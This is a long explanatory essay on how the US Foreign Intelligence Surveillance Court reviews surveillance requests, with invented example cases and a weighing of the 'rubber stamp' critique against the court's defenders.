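# Secret courts as checks on covert surveillance powers

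## How a surveillance court that sits in secret works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978, is a US federal court that rules on the government's requests to gather foreign intelligence by spying inside the United States or through American companies. The court sits behind closed doors, keeps its files secret, and hears almost every case ex parte, meaning that only the government's side is present.

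The person under surveillance is absent from the court, and there is no obvious way to include them, because a spy who hears about a wiretap stops using the phone. The US intelligence agencies' public page *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* explains that telling a dangerous target about the surveillance would generally defeat its purpose, and that federal courts hear requests for criminal wiretaps ex parte (without the other side present) for the same reason. In intelligence cases, the information is usually classified as well. But a judge in an ordinary lawsuit relies heavily on the opposing lawyer, who challenges the evidence, disputes the law and appeals. Without that lawyer, the judge has to find the weaknesses in the government's case alone. Any world authority that had to watch in secret for people building forbidden weapons or AI systems would face the same problem.

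Critics call the FISC a rubber stamp. Its defenders, including some of its own judges, describe a strict review that outsiders mostly cannot see. Assessing who is right requires knowing what the judges decide, which differs greatly between the court's two main kinds of case.

### The bargain of 1978

Before 1978, US officials wiretapped people in the name of national security without asking a judge, and it was unclear whether the Constitution allowed this. In the 1972 Keith case, the Supreme Court suggested that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, might require a warrant for national security investigations, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*. The justices expressly declined to rule on surveillance for foreign intelligence, and some lower courts allowed it without a warrant.

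The Church Committee, a Senate committee, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, summarizes the committee's finding that the executive branch had consistently conducted domestic surveillance without warrants because of people's political views, not because of any genuine security concern. This finding helps in judging the court because it identifies the abuse that Congress had in mind. Officials had treated political opponents as security threats, and nobody outside the executive branch could object.

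Congress answered with the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, which is best read as a trade. The executive branch had to put a sworn case for each target before a judge and submit to oversight by committees of Congress. In return, it got legal certainty and kept its secrets. A 1977 Senate report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called this arrangement a "secure framework" for "legitimate electronic surveillance". From the start, the act has let the Attorney General authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, if it is aimed solely at channels that only foreign powers use and is not likely to pick up an American's communications.

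### The judges, and who can appeal

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the FISC's eleven judges without confirmation by Congress. The original court had seven judges, and Congress added four in 2001. All are already federal district judges, who are trial judges with life tenure. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. Each serves a single term of at most seven years, keeps a normal caseload in their home district, and generally sits on the secret court for a week at a time.

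One judge decides each application. The full court can sit together to decide an exceptionally important question or to make its rulings consistent. Over the years, Congress has expanded the court's work beyond wiretaps to include physical searches, devices that record which numbers a phone dials, and certain business records.

A judge who denies an application must explain why in writing, and the government cannot take the same application to another judge. It can appeal to the Court of Review, a panel of three federal judges whom the Chief Justice also selects, and then to the Supreme Court. The record stays sealed throughout. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Court of Review had no need to meet until 2002.

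The appeal rules favor the government, almost unavoidably, because the target of an approved wiretap doesn't know about it and so can't appeal. Three mechanisms partly make up for this. The FISC can refer a question of law to the Court of Review. A company ordered to hand over messages under Section 702, the provision behind the court's yearly program approvals, can challenge the order and appeal if it loses. And when a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court is supposed to appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer with a security clearance, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

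### Two kinds of approval

In the older kind of case, the judge approves surveillance of a particular target under the legal tests in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*. In the newer kind, which dates from 2008, the judge approves a set of rules, and intelligence officers then choose the targets. The legal tests for this newer program, Section 702, are in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

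| | Order for a named target | Yearly approval under Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Foreign powers and their agents, Americans included | Foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad |
| What the judge examines | The evidence about this target and this phone or account | The program's paperwork and its rules |
| Who settles on each target | The judge, at the government's request | Agency staff |
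| Longest duration | 90 days for an American agent, a year for other targets | One year |
| If the judge objects | The judge denies or modifies the order | The government fixes the fault within 30 days or stops |
| Written reasons | Mandatory for a denial | Mandatory for every order |

### From request to wiretap: a named target

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer at a Virginia shipyard of passing submarine drawings to a foreign intelligence service. The engineer is a permanent resident, which makes him a "United States person" under the law. The term also covers citizens and most U.S. companies and associations. In this section, "American" means "United States person".

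An FBI agent writes a sworn application that identifies the engineer and gives the facts behind the agent's belief that he is working for a foreign power and uses a certain phone and email account. The agent also proposes minimization rules, which limit what the FBI may keep, use and share about Americans. A senior official certifies in writing that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that getting it is a significant purpose of the surveillance, and that normal investigation could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General approves both documents, which then go to the judge. Because the target is an American, a lawyer whom the presiding judge designates also reads the application and gives the judge a written analysis of its weak points.

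The judge now has to decide whether there is probable cause. In an ordinary criminal search, that means good grounds to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Here the judge looks instead at the target's status, and asks whether there are good grounds to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and is using, or is about to use, the phone and the account. Past conduct counts as well as present.

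What the government must show depends on who the target is. A foreigner qualifies merely by acting in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign government, so an embassy clerk qualifies even without any sign of wrongdoing. The test for an American is much closer to criminal law. An American qualifies by knowingly gathering intelligence in secret for a foreign power in a way that breaks, or may break, US criminal law. Engaging in terrorism or sabotage for a foreign power also qualifies.

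Americans have one more protection, which seems to be a direct response to the Church Committee. A judge may not find that an American is a foreign agent "solely" because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or political organizing. The word "solely" means that a judge can still consider a speech alongside other facts.

The judge does all this "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant", in the words of the U.S. Code, and gives some of the application only light scrutiny. The judge can reject the senior official's statement about an American target only if it is "clearly erroneous". For a foreign target, the judge need only check that the application includes the statement.

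If the judge is satisfied, the order specifies the engineer, the phone and account if known, the kind of information sought, the means of collection and the period. It can also direct the phone company to help and to keep the surveillance secret. Collection then runs for up to 90 days, after which the FBI must stop or request an extension, normally from the same judge, who may also review how agents have handled what they learned about Americans.

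In an emergency, the Attorney General can start a wiretap before a judge approves it, but must notify a judge at the time and submit a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance ends. The government may not use what it learned about any American without that person's consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves its use.

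### Why Congress added approval of whole programs

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began collecting international communications with suspected links to terrorism without seeking approval from the FISC, because it considered the 1978 procedures too burdensome. After the program became public in 2005, the administration sought the court's approval.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) let the government decide in January 2007 whether there was probable cause to link someone in a communication to Al Qaeda or an allied group. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court took back that decision, so a judge again had to approve every target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap" and asked Congress to change the law. Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section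 702 in July 2008.

So the dispute was over who decides on each target, and for foreigners abroad the government won that power. Intelligence agencies have used Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, as McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Eleven part-time judges could not weigh the evidence on each of them, as the older procedure required. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), if Congress does not revive the provision, the government will generally need an order for each target once the remaining approvals run out.

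### From request to collection: a program

A second invented case is set in early 2025, when Section 702 was in force. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, send the FISC a certification, the yearly document, sworn and sealed, by which the government asks the court to approve a Section 702 program and its rules. This one is for intelligence on the spread of nuclear weapons. It doesn't have to list the phones, accounts or premises at which collection will take place.

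The certification comes with three sets of rules. Targeting rules are meant to keep collection aimed at people outside the United States and to prevent officials from intentionally collecting messages they know are purely domestic. Minimization rules cover what happens to Americans' information after it is collected. Query rules cover searches of the stored messages. The judge normally has 30 days to check that the certification is complete and that the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

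Suppose the judge finds the query rules too loose. The government must then either fix them within 30 days or stop the program (or not begin it). It can also appeal. The Court of Review then has 60 days to decide whether the correction must take effect during the appeal, and collection may continue at least until it decides. In this example, the government tightens the rules and the judge approves them.

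An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for intercepting communications, takes an interest in a broker in Dubai who sells vacuum pumps of a type useful for enriching uranium. The analyst checks that the broker is a foreigner, that he appears to be abroad, and that his email is likely to yield foreign intelligence. Nobody has to show probable cause that he is anyone's agent, and the judge who approved the program is never told about him. The analyst adds his email address to the collection list, and an American email company, already under a written directive to assist, hands over his messages.

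The law bars officials from intentionally targeting an American anywhere, or anyone they know to be in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of a particular person in the United States. Agency staff apply these limits to each target, and the judge has approved only the procedure they are supposed to follow.

### How an American's messages get in, and what a query is

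The broker emails a pump manufacturer in Ohio, and the company's sales manager replies. The NSA now has her reply because it is in his inbox. She is an American in Ohio, so the agency could not lawfully have targeted her under Section 702. This is usually called incidental collection. It is a normal result of targeting foreigners who sometimes talk to Americans, and it doesn't require any mistake or breach of the rules.

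From this point on, the sales manager's protection is minimization. The 1978 Act defines this as procedures "reasonably designed" to limit the collection and retention of private information about Americans who have not consented, and to prohibit sharing it, as far as the country's need for foreign intelligence allows. If her reply turns up in an intelligence report, the report should normally leave out her name unless readers need it to understand the intelligence. Agencies may keep and share evidence of a crime. Officials therefore have to balance privacy against intelligence needs in each case. The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center each follow their own version of the rules.

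Suppose the FBI has a full national security investigation open into the broker's network, which allows it to take his raw messages into its own systems. Some months later, an agent in Cleveland gets a tip that the Ohio company is helping a foreign weapons program, and he types the sales manager's email address into the database. This search, called a query, collects nothing new, but it pulls her messages out of a mass of other people's. The agent ran it because he wanted to know about her.

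Under the version of the law Congress passed in 2024, the agent needed up-to-date training, a written factual justification and approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. A query about a politician or a news organization needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. The FBI also had to keep a record of each search for an American. The U.S. Code barred FBI searches designed solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for duties in litigation, so the query would have been unlawful if the agent had only wanted evidence that the sales manager was cheating on her taxes.

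None of those steps involves a judge. The FISC approved the query rules months earlier, before anyone at the FBI had heard of the sales manager. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want Congress to require a warrant at this point, Sledge reports, and the question splits both parties. The shipyard engineer's case weakens the argument that reading the messages is no new intrusion because the government already holds them lawfully. The FBI had to persuade a judge that he was probably a foreign agent before it could read his email on purpose, whereas a supervisor who was persuaded that the search met the FBI's query rules could approve reading the part of the sales manager's email that the NSA had incidentally collected.

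## The case that the court is a rubber stamp

The FBI supervisor who approves a search for the Ohio sales manager's email can truthfully say that a judge approved the rules. Critics worry that a judge who almost never refuses still lends a judge's authority to whatever officials do next. *The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* (2014), a law journal note, recounts that Representative Robert McClory raised this worry while Congress was working on the 1978 act. He thought a court of "patsies" might be worse than no court, because the executive branch could rely on the judges instead of restraining itself, and later blame them. After the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, President Obama and top intelligence officials defended its surveillance by pointing out that the FISC had approved it.

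Critics usually cite the court's approval rate, which is above 99 percent, but their better argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that even a careful, honest judge on the court will approve too much because of the job Congress created. Goitein and Patel (2015) wrote in *What Went Wrong With the FISA Court*, "The problem with the FISA Court is FISA," meaning the 1978 act and its amendments. James Robertson, a retired judge who sat on the court from 2002 to 2005, wrote the report's foreword. He had "no criticism" of the court and blamed the "mission creep" of the statute.

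### One side, every time

Criminal courts also approve searches after hearing only one side, and the Justice Department relied on that comparison in 1978 when it advised Congress that the new court was constitutional. Laurence Silberman, then a law professor, answered that the comparison left out the trial, where a defendant's lawyer can challenge the search that the judge approved. Congress accepted this argument and required the government to notify people when it used evidence from this surveillance against them in court. The requirement provided little protection, because most foreign intelligence never reaches a courtroom and, according to Goitein and Patel, no defendant had ever seen the application behind the surveillance.

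Since targets can't appeal, the Court of Review mostly hears about errors that hurt the government. Companies that receive orders can object, but they have no duty to protect the people under surveillance. Goitein and Patel found only one company that had challenged surveillance under the temporary 2007 law that preceded Section 702. That company was Yahoo, which lost before the Court of Review in 2008, as Robert Timothy Reagan (2023) records in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation*, a Federal Judicial Center history. Congress provided for amici in 2015, but Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January that the court still heard only from the government in too many cases.

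The government also has the advantage of appearing in every case. Its lawyers can learn every secret ruling and every judge's habits, while each judge sits for about a week at a time and no opposing lawyers build up the same knowledge. Officials seem to have used this advantage at least once. According to Reagan's history, the journalist Charlie Savage reported that they presented an unusually bold request around the start of 2007, while a judge they considered sympathetic was on duty. The court then changed its procedures so that the government would know less about the judges' schedule.

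A judge also risks more by wrongly refusing a wiretap than by wrongly approving one. If the target of a refused wiretap goes on to bomb a train station, investigators will probably find the refusal, whereas the file on a harmless person who was wiretapped stays sealed and that person never finds out. Refusing takes more work too, because the judge has to write out the reasons.

This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured how much such fears influence the judges. But the judges did live through something close to what they are said to fear. Before 2001 the court enforced a "wall" that limited what intelligence investigators could pass to criminal prosecutors, so that prosecutors couldn't use the easier intelligence procedure to build ordinary cases. After the September 11 attacks, the wall took much of the blame for the failure to stop the hijackers. (Goitein and Patel dispute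 this, pointing out that the 9/11 Commission's report attributed most of the missed chances to poor judgment by individual analysts.) Congress loosened the law, and when the judges tried in 2002 to keep some of the limits, the Court of Review overruled them in the first appeal it ever heard. A judge could easily conclude that refusals lead to blame or reversal. But the episode also counts against the critics, because all seven judges had agreed to resist when the pressure to go along must have been at its worst.

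### One person picks the judges

The Chief Justice's power to choose the whole court was controversial before the court existed. Christopher Pyle of Mount Holyoke College told senators in 1978 that seven handpicked judges would load "the dice very heavily in favor of the search". A House committee wanted the chief judge of each judicial circuit to nominate candidates instead.

*The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* describes how that plan was lost in a confused series of votes. The full House first voted to drop the warrant requirement for foreigners. Because that would leave so few applications, it also voted to abolish the special court and let ordinary district courts handle them. The next day it restored the warrant requirement but forgot to restore the court. House negotiators took this unworkable bill into talks with the Senate and agreed to one close to the Senate's version, in which the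 Chief Justice chose all the judges.

Republican presidents appointed all three Chief Justices who have held the power to choose the court's judges. By 2013, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute, Republican presidents had also appointed ten of the court's eleven judges to the federal bench. Palmer (2016), in *Does the Chief Justice Make Partisan Appointments to Special Courts and Panels?*, simulated the choices a neutral Chief Justice would have made over 36 years and found a less than 1 percent chance of so many Republican appointees. Some defenders say that Chief Justice Roberts simply wanted experienced judges who were young enough for the extra work. Palmer, however, found no sign that Chief Justices select on age or experience.

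The judges' earlier careers were also weighted toward the government's side. Brookings has counted 37 former prosecutors among the judges chosen for the court and five former public defenders, only one of whom had done the job for more than ten years.

It is much harder to show whether any of this changes rulings. Seabrook and Cole (2016) found in *Secret Law* that the court had become far more conservative than the district courts as a whole, and they worried about its ability to check the executive. Palmer cites 2007 work by the law professor Theodore Ruger for a similar worry, that Republican panels may defer more to the government on security. Ruger was more measured in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *How Three Decades Of Conservative Chief Justices Turned The FISA Court Into A Rubber Stamp* (2013). He thought the judges' changes to applications suggested that they took "a real look" but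 left open whether the court was a balanced check.

Aftergood (2013) points out in *Did Justice Roberts Reshape the FISA Court?* that the court approved nearly everything before Roberts, too. This rebuts the narrow claim that his choices tilted the court toward the government. It doesn't show what a court picked by someone else would do, because Roberts's predecessors were also Republican appointees with the same sole power to choose the court's judges.

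### Approving rules instead of searches

Goitein and Patel's most fundamental objection is that much of the court's work is no longer judging. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes and bars them from giving general legal advice. The Justice Department conceded in 1978 that a secret court that hears from only one party raised a "difficult" question under Article III, but concluded that the court met Article III's requirements because a judge would apply the law to the facts about a particular target.

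Under Section 702, the court does not rule on particular targets. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher, 2016) calls the result "bulk adjudication". Walter Mondale's criticism carries some weight because he served on the Church Committee and was vice president when the 1978 act passed. Robertson said of the court's role in such programs that it "is not adjudication, it is approval". He thought Congress had turned the court into something like an administrative agency, which approves rules for other people to follow.

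The difference matters because a judge can learn little from rules alone. Under the NSA's 2009 targeting rules, an analyst decided whether someone was a foreigner abroad from "the totality of the circumstances", using one or more of several kinds of information. A judge reading those rules can't tell how an analyst will treat the pump broker in Dubai. Goitein and Patel argue that the judge can properly conclude only that someone could apply the rules lawfully in at least one imaginable case.

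Ordinary courts also sometimes review rules in the abstract. But when they upheld police checkpoints for drunk drivers, they let drivers challenge a particular stop later by showing that officers had carried it out unlawfully. The Ohio sales manager can't do that, because nobody tells her that the FBI read her email. The judge also couldn't question the government's statement that a program served a foreign intelligence purpose, even if the statement was clearly wrong. According to Goitein's testimony, the number of Section 702 targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

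The description of a judge with no facts is slightly exaggerated, since the government also reports its breaches to the court and the judges have sometimes tightened the rules in response. A yearly review of the rules is also more oversight than exists when US agencies collect foreigners' messages outside the United States, generally under a presidential order and with no judge involved. But Section 702 covers collection inside the country, where it replaced a judge's decision on each target whenever the foreigner was talking to an American. Robertson's complaint is strongest in those cases. Adding a lawyer to argue against the government would only partly answer it, because that lawyer would be arguing about the same abstract rules.

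### How nearly everyone's phone records became "relevant"

The critics' main example depends on the meaning of the word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks. Before 2001, the FBI could ask the FISC for records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible thing" and dropped the link to a foreign agent. The government now needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The law still appeared to cover only particular records that an investigator had some reason to want.

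By then the NSA had begun, without asking any court, to collect metadata in bulk. Metadata records who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not the content. In 2004 the FISC approved the bulk collection of Internet metadata under another provision that used the word "relevant", though it admitted that this was "an exceptionally broad form of collection". On May 24, 2006, thirteen days after *USA Today* reported that phone companies were helping the NSA, the court approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 on similar reasoning.

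The court approved the phone records program without a written opinion, and the program ran for seven years before any opinion explained why it was lawful. The legal question affected almost everyone in the country who used a phone, and no court had answered it before. The judge heard only the government's evidence and arguments, although the court already had the power to invite outside lawyers. No phone company challenged an order before Snowden's disclosures.

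In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the orders, which Snowden had leaked. It required Verizon to give the NSA all of its phone metadata every day. The court finally set out its reasons that August. It held that information is relevant if it "bears upon, or is pertinent to," an investigation. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the phone companies' records and that some of those terrorists were unknown. The government said it needed the whole collection to trace their connections, so the court found all of it relevant, although it accepted that the vast majority of Americans had no link to terrorism. Goitein and Patel say the court treated irrelevant data as relevant because the NSA needed it to find the relevant data.

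The court did require the NSA to search the records only with a phone number, or a similar term, that the agency had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist organization. For most of the program, NSA staff decided whether they had those grounds. The court took over the decision for a time in 2009, after the agency broke the court's orders, and again in 2014 at the Obama administration's request.

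Later evidence also weakened the claim that the government needed everything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files, reported in 2014 that it knew of no case in which the program had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued over the program, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard both sides. In May 2015 it ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program, but it did not decide whether the program was constitutional. It held that the government could not collect everyone's records just because some might prove useful in a later investigation, since that reading would put no limit on the NSA's power. Section 215 expired on June 1. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection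 under that section after a 180-day transition but left the existing program's status during the transition unclear. On June 29 the FISC wrote that the Second Circuit's rulings did not bind it, that it "respectfully disagrees", and that collection could continue through the transition.

Mondale and colleagues saw the affair as a return to what agencies did before 1978. It is the critics' best evidence, because for once an outside court examined the FISC's reading of a law and rejected it. But the lack of an opposing argument can't fully explain why the FISC sided with the government. By the June ruling, the judge had the opposing case in full, written by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, and still ruled for the government. Perhaps the FISC found it hard to give up a position it had held for nine years, or perhaps the judge thought the Second Circuit was wrong.

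### Going around the court

Between 2001 and 2007, the executive branch showed that it could conduct surveillance without the court. In October 2001 President Bush authorized a set of secret programs, code-named Stellar Wind, which collected the metadata described above and the contents of some international calls and emails. The 1978 act defined its procedures as the "exclusive means" for this kind of surveillance inside the country. The administration later argued that the President had inherent constitutional power to act without them, and that fighting Al Qaeda required more "speed and agility" than the court allowed. The *New York Times* revealed the collection of contents on December 16, 2005. Judge Robertson resigned from the FISC the next day.

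The programs came under the court's supervision one at a time: Internet metadata in 2004, phone records in 2006 and contents in January 2007. Judge Malcolm Howard signed the January orders, which let officials decide whether there was probable cause. Savage's report about a sympathetic judge concerns these orders, which the NSA's director called "innovative and complex". They lasted less than three months in their original form. On April 3 a different duty judge, Roger Vinson, began returning those decisions to the court. The court had "balked", in Goitein's word, so the government turned to Congress.

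Officials went around the court when they expected a refusal and had the law changed when they got one. Critics can conclude that a judge who knows this has good reason to look for a way to approve a program, if only to keep it where a judge can see it. Mondale and colleagues treat the path from the secret program to Section 702 as a textbook case of overreach and secrecy leading to more overreach.

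The same facts can also be used to argue that the court was more than a rubber stamp, because the administration went back to it three times after insisting it didn't need it. Justice Department officials pressed for the first move in 2004, well before any newspaper had the story, because they thought the Internet program needed a basis in statute. By the third, customers were suing the phone companies and a federal judge in Michigan had ruled the collection of contents unconstitutional. Officials wanted the FISC's approval because it carried legal weight that the President's signature did not. Vinson's ruling is also hard to reconcile with the rubber-stamp view, since a court that approved whatever it was given would have renewed the January orders unchanged.

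The reply is right that the court's approval was clearly worth having, but the court had no power to make anyone ask for it. The contents program ran without its approval for more than four years before the *Times* story and for another year afterward. Those involved in the bypass also faced fairly few consequences. Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008. One lawsuit against the government had unusually strong evidence, because officials had accidentally given the lawyers of an Islamic charity in Oregon a top-secret document that apparently showed surveillance under the program. The courts would not let the charity use the document. A federal judge still ruled for the charity in 2010, relying on officials' public statements, but an appeals court threw out the ruling in 2012 because Congress had never waived the government's immunity from such claims.

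## The case that the court checks the government before it rules

The court's defenders answer that when the government does come to the FISC, the judges do most of their checking before it submits a final application. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, made this argument in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in the months after Snowden's disclosures. Walton (2013) wrote that the approval rate of more than 99 percent covers only final applications, and that by that stage the government has altered many of its requests and dropped others, "often after an indication that a judge would not approve them."

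Walton gave no figure in his first letter, in July, because the court had just begun counting. In October he reported that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted over the previous three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The changes were to the facts the government supplied or the powers it received. MLex (2026) reported that James Boasberg, a later presiding judge, gave a similar figure of about 20 percent at a privacy conference in March 2026. He said judges ask how the government knows that the target will use a particular computer and his wife won't, or that a suspicious contact wasn't innocent.

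### From draft to order

In the shipyard engineer's case, the FBI agent who suspects him collects the facts. FBI rules dating from 2001 require the agent to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement. A lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence then prepares the application and seeks the department's approval. If an FBI supervisor or the lawyer thinks the evidence is thin, the request may go no further, and nobody outside the executive branch will know it existed.

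If the request survives, the lawyer sends the court a proposed application, or "read copy", which is nearly final but lacks the senior officials' signatures. The court's Rule 9(a) requires this draft at least seven days before the government wants a ruling, except after an emergency wiretap. The seven-day requirement was already in the court's 2006 rules (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2006), so the draft stage predates the criticism of 2013. To prevent judge shopping, the court's staff now withhold the name of the week's duty judge until the preceding Friday evening, after the deadline for drafts has passed, according to the court's public account of its procedures.

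A staff lawyer at the court, called a legal adviser, then reads the draft and usually phones the Justice Department with questions, such as how the FBI knows that the email account is the engineer's. The adviser writes an analysis for the judge and may recommend a hearing, a shorter wiretap or extra reporting. The court keeps this analysis with the judge's notes, so when the FBI asks to renew the wiretap 90 days later, the next judge can see what worried the last one. This offsets some of the advantage the government gets from appearing in every case. But the advisers work for the judge. None of them is assigned to argue for the engineer, and they depend on the government for the facts.

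The judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a provisional view, which the adviser passes to the government. The judge might be ready to approve the request, want more facts, or intend to refuse all or part of it. The Justice Department can then add evidence, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, or file the application unchanged and see whether the judge refuses it. At a hearing, the judge can question an FBI witness under oath.

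The department can also drop a request at this stage, which is the second point where a request can fail out of public view. The judge has to give written reasons only for denying a final application, so a dropped request may leave no written refusal. The federal courts' administrative office now counts such withdrawals, while the department's own figures start with final applications (Department of Justice, 2026). For 2025, the courts' figures include three outright denials and the department's include none.

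Under Rule 9(b), the government must submit the final application, with all its signatures, by 10 a.m. on the day it wants a ruling, and must point out anything that has changed since the draft. It can still withdraw the application if it learns that the judge will refuse. A judge who approves the application can rewrite the order, shorten the wiretap or demand special reports.

The government also has duties after the court issues an order. When FBI agents search a home or office, they must report back, normally within 90 days, on what they did and whether they followed the order. If officials discover that they gave the court a false statement, left out an important fact or broke the order, Rule 13 requires them to tell the judge immediately and in writing.

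For Section 702, the government usually sent its draft about a month early, and several legal advisers reviewed it. The court says it has substantively modified every one of these applications since 2015 and on three occasions found one legally deficient. In one dispute, Lawfare reported, the court found fault in 2018 with the FBI's rules for searching and handling stored messages, and the government submitted revised rules.

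### Would a feared court refuse more, or less?

Defenders can also argue that the court restrains the government mainly by discouraging weak requests before they are filed. The Justice Department's lawyers deal with the same small court every week and need its judges to trust them. A careless request wastes time and leads the judges to question the next one harder. So the lawyers turn away weak cases themselves, and one would expect a court they take seriously to refuse few requests.

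This is plausible but hard to test, because a court that approved everything would also issue very few refusals. The drafts give some evidence. If fear of the judges had removed all the weak requests, the drafts would have arrived needing little change, yet by Walton's count nearly a quarter of matters needed substantive changes. The judges and their staff were evidently catching problems that the Justice Department's lawyers hadn't been worried enough to fix beforehand.

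The draft stage may even weaken the deterrent. A lawyer with a doubtful request can submit it as a draft, learn what the judge thinks and withdraw it without a formal refusal. The rule against taking a refused request to another judge applies, as worded, when a judge "denies" it, so it isn't clear that the rule covers a withdrawn draft. The loophole is modest, because the legal advisers would probably recognize the request if it came back in another judge's week.

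The bulk collection of phone records is a harder case for the defenders, because the court renewed it for seven years without a written opinion even though the applications got extra scrutiny. Walton wrote that they went through a "more exacting" version of the procedure. The government typically submitted drafts more than a week ahead, and the staff lawyer and the judge both spent longer on them, partly because the court demanded detailed information about how the NSA was running the program. The procedure seems much better at testing the facts and conditions of a request than at making a judge reconsider a legal theory that a colleague has already accepted.

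Judge John Bates, then the presiding judge, issued rules in 2010 that address part of this problem. The government must tell the court in writing when a request raises a new question of law or technology, and it must submit a legal memorandum on any new legal issue. Before asking to use a new surveillance technique, it must explain how the technique works and what legal problems it seems to raise. These rules should make it harder for a large change to pass as a routine request. But they rely on the government to notice and report anything new, and they didn't reopen the question of phone records, which was no longer new by 2010.

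### The refusal of January 2025

In January 2025 the FISC refused to let the FBI use a secret surveillance technique. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a redacted version of the opinion in July, and its news release gave the reason for the refusal (ODNI, 2025).

The judge in the shipyard case had to find probable cause about the engineer's phone and email account as well as the engineer himself. The FBI's request to use the new technique failed the equivalent requirement because it didn't show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, "each of the facilities or places" where the FBI would direct the surveillance. The question was novel or significant enough for the court to appoint an amicus, and the Justice Department had to give the opinion to congressional committees within 45 days.

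The refusal shows that the court is not a rubber stamp in the strictest sense, approving every request. A judge rejected an FBI request in a written opinion because it didn't meet the statute. The redactions hide the details of the technique and its targets, so readers can't tell how much surveillance the refusal prevented. The request also involved a new technique and an outside lawyer, which made a searching review more likely. The case is therefore little evidence of how the court treats the ordinary wiretap requests that make up most of its work.

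Five years earlier, the same clause had led to an approval. The FBI sent in its draft in December 2018, and Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in March 2020, according to *In re Redacted, Non-U.S. Persons*, a case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public database. She appointed as amici David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist. They urged her to read "facility" narrowly. She gave the word its broad, ordinary meaning and approved the surveillance, but decided that a judge must find probable cause for each phone number separately. The fifteen months between draft and ruling are good evidence that the court doesn't simply sign what it receives, though not that long deliberation favors the target.

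The government also lost a case that began in 2022, when an unnamed private party challenged a directive to assist with Section 702 surveillance. The FISC modified the directive, and the Court of Review upheld that decision in 2023. In that case and the one from January 2025, the judge had help from someone outside the government, but the judges had no such help in their best-known attempt to limit the government.

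### The judges' stand in 2002

In March 2002 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, issued new rules for cooperation between intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors. The Justice Department then asked the FISC to remove the "wall" between them in every case "now or ever before the Court". *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Lamberth, 2002), written by the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, for all seven judges, granted most of the request. But prosecutors still could not recommend that intelligence officials start, continue or expand surveillance under the 1978 act, or direct it toward a criminal case. The judges also required the FBI to invite the Justice Department's intelligence lawyers to its meetings with prosecutors. If those lawyers couldn't attend, they had to receive a written account so that the court could learn of the meeting.

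Lamberth based this power on the judges' authority to modify minimization rules, and he treated contacts between investigators and prosecutors as a kind of sharing that those rules cover. He was concerned about how much the act already let the government do, such as watch an American's home, workplace and car at the same time without meeting the usual criminal standard of probable cause. A prosecutor who could direct such an investigation would have powers that aren't available under ordinary criminal procedure.

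The May opinion didn't come with a surveillance order, so the government couldn't appeal it directly. It appealed two later orders that imposed the same conditions on the surveillance of an American it suspected of helping international terrorists. The FISC had labeled its order a grant "as modified". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re: Sealed Case* (2002) treated this as a denial because the FISC had rejected a significant part of what the government asked for, so the panel could hear the appeal.

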